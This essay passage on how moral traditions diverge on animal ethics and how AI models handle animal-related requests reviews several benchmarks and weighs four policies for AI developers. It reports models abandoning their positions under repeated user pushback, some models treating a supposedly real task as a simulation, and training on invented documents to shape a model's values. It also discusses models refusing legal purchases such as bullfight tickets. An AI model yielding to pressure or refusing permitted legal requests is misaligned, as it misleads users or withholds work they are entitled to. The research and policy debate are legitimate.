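Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons why present agreement is a poor guide to agreement after long reflection. People now agree on goods such as health partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Even a farmer who cares only about money wants healthy cows. People also conform to avoid disapproval or to keep trading partners happy. Finally, nobody has reflected for very long, so people whose views are still close may end up far apart after much more reflection.

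Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which is a high standard. They accept that people with different values might agree on which improvements to make first. Stopping needless cruelty could easily be one of these. Their doubts apply more strongly to agreement on whether humans should use animals at all.

Religious permission is a more direct obstacle. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may be willing to reflect only while holding certain religious beliefs fixed. A Muslim who is certain that God permits meat will assume that an argument against all meat-eating contains a mistake, even if they can't find it. Learning more about sheep won't change this, because the permission doesn't depend on what sheep are like. Kook could avoid this obstacle because he read the permission in Genesis as a concession, but other Jews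 don't have to read it that way.

Sacred reasons cause a similar problem. Hindu reverence for cows does not extend to chickens, and learning that a chicken suffers as much as a cow would not make the chicken sacred. Sacred reasons can also favor killing, as in the sacrifices at Gadhimai. Concern for a species also differs from concern for individual animals. Whiteley's *The Hopi and eagle share a long relationship* defends the Hopi practice of gathering eagles by arguing that the Hopi take few and have a strong interest in keeping the species plentiful. This answers a conservationist's objection, but not an objection based on concern for the individual eagle.

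Disagreement over mercy killing is harder to explain away because both sides are trying to be kind. Suppose a cow has a broken spine and will die in pain within a week. A vet who cares about welfare would kill it at once. A monk following Jain or Buddhist teaching would nurse it until it died. They agree about the cow's pain and prospects, but part of their dispute is still factual in Brandt's sense, since the monk believes that killing brings bad karma. But people can disagree about such cases without believing in karma. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Psychology* cites a study in Chiapas, Mexico, in which rural Mayan people judged causing a harm no worse than allowing the same harm, while urban Mayan people nearby judged it substantially worse. Someone who shares the urban view has more reason to hesitate before killing the cow.

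The cow's case also shows that the endpoints can conflict. Under a rule against all killing, the cow would suffer a week of pain that its keepers could prevent by killing it. So traditions that agreed to stop killing animals for food could still disagree about how to treat the animals they kept.

History gives little reason to expect steady progress. Japan's government abandoned the old norm against meat within a few years, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count modern farming as a possible case of moral decline. People now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals each year, most of them from factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. Protests by the victims helped movements against slavery and discrimination succeed, but farmed animals cannot protest.

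These reversals are weaker evidence about reflection than they first appear. Japanese reformers wanted a stronger nation, and factory farms spread because they made meat cheap. Neither change happened because people thought carefully about animals and decided they mattered less. The same caution applies to changes in the other direction, since Chinese monks gave up meat because an emperor ordered them to.

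### How far agreement could go

The arguments support an overlapping consensus against needless cruelty, but how much it rules out depends on what people count as a need. The traditions agree most clearly in rejecting pain inflicted for amusement. They would probably also reject pain for trivial gains, as Moshe Feinstein did in his ruling on white veal. They divide over pain that makes food cheaper, but cheapness is a weak defence for people who could pay for cage-free eggs without going short of anything. Informed people from all six traditions could therefore realistically accept a ban on the harshest cages in rich countries, each for their own reasons.

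Moral traditions would not all agree to stop killing animals for food, even after reflection. Jain premises already require stopping, and many Buddhists could come to the same view through the argument that buyers share the blame for slaughter. Jews, Christians and Muslims could agree only by reinterpreting a permission to eat meat that most of them regard as settled, and people who care only about welfare could still accept meat from animals that lived well. Agreement to end all use of animals is even less likely. Only the rights view clearly requires it, and several of the traditions have laws or customs about caring for working animals, based on the assumption that people will go on keeping them.

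People whose moral views do not converge may still be able to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this moral trade, in which each side gives up something it values less in return for something it values more. For example, vegetarians could pay a shop to sell plant-based food more cheaply. Another of their examples is paying to free a caged bird, but this can lead trappers to catch more birds, as Buddhist life release can.

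Cheap, nutritious substitutes for meat would change the argument more than further reflection on scripture would. Catholics would find it harder to call slaughter necessary, and Linzey's case against eating meat would apply to far more Christians. The same reasoning would not apply in the same way to Muslims who sacrifice a sheep at Eid al-Adha, because they kill it as an act of worship and not for lack of other food.

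## Whose norms about animals an AI model follows

A company that offers an AI model worldwide needs to decide now how the model should answer a user in Seoul who asks for a dog stew recipe, even though moral traditions can keep disagreeing about animals for centuries. If the company never decides, the model will still answer, following whatever norms it learned in training.

### How norms get into a model

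A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Most of that text takes some norms for granted. If it contains many recipes for pork and hardly any for dog, the model will treat pork as ordinary food and dog as strange.

Small differences in wording can matter at this stage. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) compared matched passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature of language at a time. Researchers trained a small model on each version and tested how it reasoned about animals. Nine of the ten features made a significant difference. Animal advocates who edit Wikipedia or publish reports may therefore influence future models, and so may meat companies. But the test model was tiny by current standards, and a large model trained on far more text may be harder to influence.

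Developers can also deliberately add text to a model's training data. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 invented documents, such as reports from research institutions. The documents described AI systems as naturally developing empathy for non-humans, but contained no instructions to care about animals. The trained model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for the same model trained on questions with compassionate answers. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the documents and graded the test answers, so the grading may have favored that model's own style.

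After this first stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers. People, or another AI model, then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Through this training, the model picks up the norms of whoever does the comparing. If they find a recipe for roast lamb helpful and one for dog disturbing, the model learns to treat the two differently. Later training can also erase what the model learned earlier. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both of their models on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores ended up almost equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

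A model's behaviour also depends on the principles its developer publishes and uses in training. A business that builds a product on the model then adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, which customers usually don't see. A travel company, for example, could use its system prompt to steer customers away from elephant rides.

### Which animals models protect

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) created the largest set of statements for testing models' views on animals in *Speciesism in AI*. They used a model to write 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as a remark about a soft new pigskin jacket, and checked them by hand. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

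The gap shows that the models have the concept of speciesism and mostly give answers that match ordinary opinion. It is not evidence of bad reasoning, since most people would also see nothing wrong with a leather jacket. The models condemned fur most often, in 49% of statements, followed by hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). This order fits Western countries, where many people object to fur and few to meat. The researchers deliberately limited the statements to attitudes common in the English-speaking West, and left out cats and dogs because people there already protect them.

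In a separate test, the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating particular animals. The models objected or refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but approved or raised no objection 59% of the time when it was a pig, cow or chicken. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception and objected to most of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens too. A Hindu in Delhi would also object to killing or eating cows, while an elderly customer of a dog stew restaurant in Seoul would accept eating dogs. The models followed neither person's norms, at least when the prompts were in English and didn't say where the user was.

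The models also agreed less than Americans did with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". But when they had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always picked one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, more consistently than American adults did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their training data may have included the questionnaires.

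### What models do when they act for a customer

A model's opinions may not predict what it does when it makes purchases for someone. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips in 13 scenarios. In the Seville scenario, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle, and the model finds seven options. Two are a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and the other five include a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options and ran every version three times, for 156 results per model.

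A model that chose at random would have avoided harmful options 65% of the time, because that is the average share of harmless options in a scenario. None of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time.

However, random choice is a poor standard because the researchers wrote each harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request. Someone who wants an authentic Seville spectacle may well be hoping for a bullfight. The results show that most models put the customer's apparent wish ahead of the animal. The researchers did not test human travel agents, who might have made the same bookings, so the results do not show that the models give animals less weight than people in the same job do.

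The differences between activities are better evidence of whose norms the models follow. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They readily booked horse-drawn carriages in New York and tickets to the Melbourne Cup, a horse race. A simple preference for Western customs would not explain this pattern, since the models accepted American carriages and Moroccan camel rides about equally.

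Brazilek and colleagues suggest that public debate explains why models avoid some activities more than others. They measured what share of the searches, news articles and Wikipedia text about each activity concerned animal welfare. The larger that share, the more often models avoided the activity, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match). The total amount of criticism was a weaker predictor, and its correlation of 0.30 could easily be chance. With only 13 activities, even the first result is fragile, and it depends heavily on Wikipedia, because the share of news coverage alone had a correlation of just 0.10. If this explanation is right, models would do little to protect animals whose suffering nobody discusses, in any country.

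In many cases, the system prompt changed behaviour far more than the choice of model did. When the researchers presented the travel agent as an ethical company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, every model avoided harm more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points and by 48 on average.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence on instructions in a farming game. Nine models drove tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or go round it, usually using two units, and it always had fuel to spare. One version of the system prompt said that the team's morality would count towards its score, but did not define morality or mention animals. The table shows how often six models that reason before answering drove over the animal.

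| Model | With the instruction on morality | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

These models clearly have a norm against killing animals needlessly, but they hardly ever act on it without a reminder. Other details in the instructions also easily weakened the reminder's effect. Adding four bullet points on how the tractor worked raised the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%. The same model's rate also rose with the fuel needed to go round an animal, from 17% at one unit to 39% at eight.

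This was still a game, and people run over animals in video games without wanting to harm real ones. The prompts told the models to treat the shift as real, but some models described it as a simulation anyway.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and over boars more often than pigs. These results seem to contradict the test in which models protected dolphins but not pigs, probably because a model's treatment of a species depends on the setting. A pig is food in a recipe, but on a farm it is somebody's property, so a driver tries not to damage it.

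*HarvestBench* includes newer models than the other tests, but their developers have since released stronger ones. None of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and their behavior can't be reliably predicted from earlier releases. In the travel test, for example, GPT-5.5 avoided harm in 19% of cases, about half as often as the older GPT-4.1.

People who want AI to be kinder to animals ran most of these experiments. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group founded for that purpose. In the travel and tractor tests, a program counted bookings and dead animals, so the researchers' views could affect the choice of scenarios but not the scoring.

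### What cultural pressure does to a model's position

Users often argue back, and many defend a practice as part of their culture. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called MANTA to test seven models in about 1,088 conversations each. A conversation starts with an everyday question, such as which anti-bark collar to buy for a dog. The user then asks directly about the animal's welfare and pushes back three times. The objections may be economic, practical, scientific, social ("most people don't agonize over this") or cultural (the practice "has been part of our culture for thousands of years").

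Another AI model scored how well each model kept its position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, and Gemini Flash Lite came last with 0.31. Every model scored lower after the third objection than after the first. Models also defended some animals better than others, averaging 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates.

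Social and economic objections weakened the models' positions most. The effect of cultural objections remains unclear because only 595 of nearly 23,000 objections were cultural, about 85 per model, and the researchers call those results exploratory. The scores are also uncertain. Three human experts who rated 40 of Claude's conversations agreed poorly with one another and on average scored them 0.27 points lower than the AI judge did.

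Using such a score to judge how models should treat culture raises another problem. MANTA instructs the judge to treat any weakening of concern for animals as a failure, but a cultural objection may be a good reason for the change. A model that criticises a whale hunt and then learns that the user is Makah, with a treaty right to hunt, has reason to reconsider its advice but not whether the whale feels pain. A better test would separate changes in the model's view of the animal from changes in its view of what people may do.

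### Whether the language of the question matters

All these tests of AI models on questions about animals were in English. Research on other moral questions suggests that the models' answers could differ in Korean or Hindi, but they would not necessarily be closer to what Koreans or Hindi speakers believe.

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. For nine of the models, they also controlled which language the model reasoned in. Switching the language of the dilemma changed the share of people the models blamed by about 3.5 percentage points, while switching the language of the reasoning changed it by about 7. Models were generally more lenient in Chinese. They kept much the same priorities in both languages and mainly changed how harshly they applied them.

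The dilemmas were about conflicts between people, such as parents who demand a paternity test before they will support their son's pregnant girlfriend. The travel-agent researchers cite this work to support the idea that models treat animals differently in different languages, but the work did not test that idea.

A model answering in a particular language may not share the moral judgements of that language's speakers. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 models in six languages with those of native speakers of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The model they examined most closely reasoned mainly about consequences in every language except Hindi, where it relied more on duties but its judgements still matched native speakers'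 poorly.

A developer therefore cannot rely on translation to adapt a model to local norms. Someone who asks about beef in Hindi may get a different answer from someone who asks in English, but not necessarily one that reflects Hindu norms. These 13 models were fairly small and publicly downloadable, so the largest commercial models may do better.

### What developers and regulators have written

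Anthropic trains its AI model Claude partly on a document called a constitution, which lists animal welfare among the many values Claude should weigh when deciding whether and how to help. The list is unranked and also includes human communities and traditions, so both sides in a dispute about bullfighting could appeal to it. If a user asks Claude to book a ticket to a bullfight, the list gives Claude a reason to mention the bull's welfare but doesn't settle whether Claude should book the ticket.

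OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives priority to human safety and human rights. It directs models to describe the significant views fairly on contested moral questions. In its published statements on localization, OpenAI accepts adapting a model to the language, law and culture of a user's country, but not changing the facts. It also wants users to know when a model has left something out for legal reasons. Under that approach, a version of ChatGPT for India could omit beef recipes where the law required it, but would have to disclose the omission.

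In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. It lists non-human welfare as one of several examples that companies should consider when they look for risks, but not among the four risks that every company signing the code's safety chapter must assess. Brazilek and colleagues make this reference sound stronger than it is when they write that the code names "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk. The code does not require any particular test relating to animals, but a regulator could still ask a company whether it had considered non-human welfare.

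None of these documents says what a model should do about dog stew. Developers can choose among at least four policies:

- **Local norms:** the model follows the law and customs of the place where the user is.
- **A universal floor:** the model keeps one minimum standard everywhere, whatever the local custom.
- **The user's own values:** the model helps each person live by that person's principles.
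- **A floor with local variation:** the model keeps a minimum standard everywhere and adapts to the law, the place and the user above it.

### The four policies in four places

The table applies each policy to a request that a model might get. The assumed floor forbids hurting animals for entertainment, the kind of cruelty that moral traditions most clearly agree is wrong, but allows killing them for food.

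| Request | Local norms | Universal floor | User's own values | Floor with local variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stew recipe, Seoul, before February 2027 | Unclear: restaurants may still sell it, but most Koreans reject it | Gives the recipe | Gives the recipe | Gives the recipe and mentions the coming ban |
| The same recipe after the ban | Refuses, or suggests another meat | Gives the recipe | Gives the recipe | Explains that nobody may sell the meat, and adapts the recipe to goat |
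| Bullfight ticket, Seville | Books it | Refuses | Books it | Describes the fight, but doesn't buy the ticket |
| How to slaughter a sheep by halal rules, Flanders | Describes slaughter with a stun | Depends on whether the floor requires stunning | Follows the user's understanding of Islam | Explains the law and the Muslim views on reversible stunning |
| Beef recipe, Gujarat | Refuses, or suggests another meat | Gives the recipe | Gives the recipe | Gives the recipe and warns about the law |

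Even before the ban, a policy of following local norms is hard to apply in Seoul, because Korean law, majority opinion and the habits of older diners all differ. The ban will make the law clearer, but it does not cover eating dog meat or writing recipes for it, and a historian of Korean food could still have a good use for a recipe. Only the legal part of a model's answer should change when the ban takes effect, since the ban does not alter a dog's capacity to suffer.

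A minimum standard meant to apply across all cultures has to treat dogs and pigs alike unless there is a reason for the difference. A model that refuses to discuss eating dogs but supplies pork recipes is enforcing a Western food taboo. Koreans who complained about foreign critics of dog meat could fairly make the same complaint about such a model.

Spanish law protects bullfighting, but many Spaniards oppose it. An AI model asked to book a ticket to a bullfight in Seville takes a side in that dispute if it refuses, or if it books the ticket because bullfighting is Spanish. If it refuses, a foreign company's model will probably be the one taking that side. Supporters would also argue that a bullfight is an art and not mere entertainment, so a minimum standard worded in terms of entertainment would not settle the matter by itself.

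A model that explains how bullfights work and where the arena is leaves the decision to the user, while a model that buys the ticket helps pay for the fight. A developer could reasonably set stricter limits on what a model does than on what it tells people, because an adult can be trusted with facts about a practice that the model won't help to fund. A developer unwilling to refuse a legal purchase could have the model describe how the bull dies, suggest a flamenco show instead, and buy the ticket if the customer still wants it. That would protect fewer bulls than refusing would, but tourists would know what they were paying for.

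Muslims disagree about the reversible stunning that Flemish law requires, so a model cannot give a single Islamic answer. It can explain the law and why Muslim authorities disagree, and mention that shops may sell imported meat from unstunned animals. A model that followed each user's values would also tell one who rejects stunning how to cut an unstunned sheep's throat. Following those instructions would expose the user to prosecution and, on the balance of the evidence, cause the sheep avoidable pain. A universal minimum standard that required stunning would spare the sheep that pain, but it would also rule out kosher slaughter, even in countries that allow it, and moral traditions have not agreed on a standard that strict.

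In Gujarat, a model that follows local norms would apply a Hindu rule against eating beef to Muslims, Christians and Dalits who do not share it. The rule would also protect only some animals, since the model would presumably still give recipes for chicken. But ignoring the user's location could be dangerous, given the state's penalties for cow slaughter and the risk of vigilante attacks. A warning about these risks gives the user information they may badly need, without treating a request for a recipe as a crime, as a refusal would. The user may also be planning to cook in another state, or abroad.

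### Minorities, lock-in and who sets the floor

Following local norms is hardest on minorities, because those norms are usually the majority's. Following each user's own values protects minorities better, but only if the model knows those values. Guessing them from a name or location would often go wrong. A user called Muhammad may drink wine and eat pork, and many Hindus in southern India see no conflict between eating beef and being Hindu. A model can avoid most of these mistakes by asking the user, or by answering the question as asked and mentioning an alternative.

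An AI model that only follows each user's values doesn't protect animals the user doesn't care about, such as a dog that someone wants help training to fight. This is the main reason for the model to have a minimum standard for the treatment of animals that applies to every user.

Every policy could also make present norms harder to change. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that models which repeat common attitudes towards farm animals may entrench them. If Koreans in 2000 had relied on a model that followed local norms, it might have recommended dog stew for the hottest days of summer and described the country's few campaigners against dog meat as cranks. Those campaigners won over most of the country within a generation. A model with a strict minimum standard written in California could have set back the same change by provoking resentment, as foreign criticism did in 1988.

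One remedy is for models to describe a society's disagreements instead of a single national custom. A model asked about bullfighting could give the views of Spanish opponents as well as Spanish fans, and one asked about stunning animals before slaughter could explain that Muslims are divided. Developers would also need to revise the floor regularly and show outsiders what had changed. Basing the floor on what people would want after long reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition proposes, would avoid locking in today's views, but nobody knows how to work out what people would want.

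At present, a handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, would decide what a universal floor contains. Critics have some grounds to call this imperialism, since people in Jakarta or Seville have no vote on a company's principles. That criticism is weaker if the floor is narrow and rests on reasons that several traditions already accept, and stronger if the floor permits everything common in the company's own country. For example, a rule that blocks bullfight tickets but allows rodeo tickets would look like prejudice. The travel test suggests that models already treat similar activities very unevenly.

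Developers could base part of a minimum standard on the recommendations of the World Organisation for Animal Health, whose members include India, Spain, South Korea and Indonesia. These recommendations would not exclude kosher or halal meat. But they are weak where farming interests are strong, as the failure to agree on laying hens showed. A standard that only copied them would therefore leave out much of the suffering that farming causes.

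A narrow floor with local variation still seems the best of the four policies. It rules out the cruelty that traditions most widely condemn, gives users the legal facts they need and leaves most decisions about food and religion to them. It does little for farmed animals, which are by far the most numerous. Within this policy, a model could do more for them by answering honestly when people ask how a chicken lived, and by offering a good meatless recipe when someone wants dinner ideas.

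Developers would need to test whatever minimum standard they choose as well as write it down, because the tractor game suggests that a model can have a norm and fail to apply it once its instructions are about something else. The tests would need to cover ordinary products, many languages and system prompts that never mention animals. Businesses could then add stricter rules of their own, as the ethical travel company did, but could not turn off the minimum.
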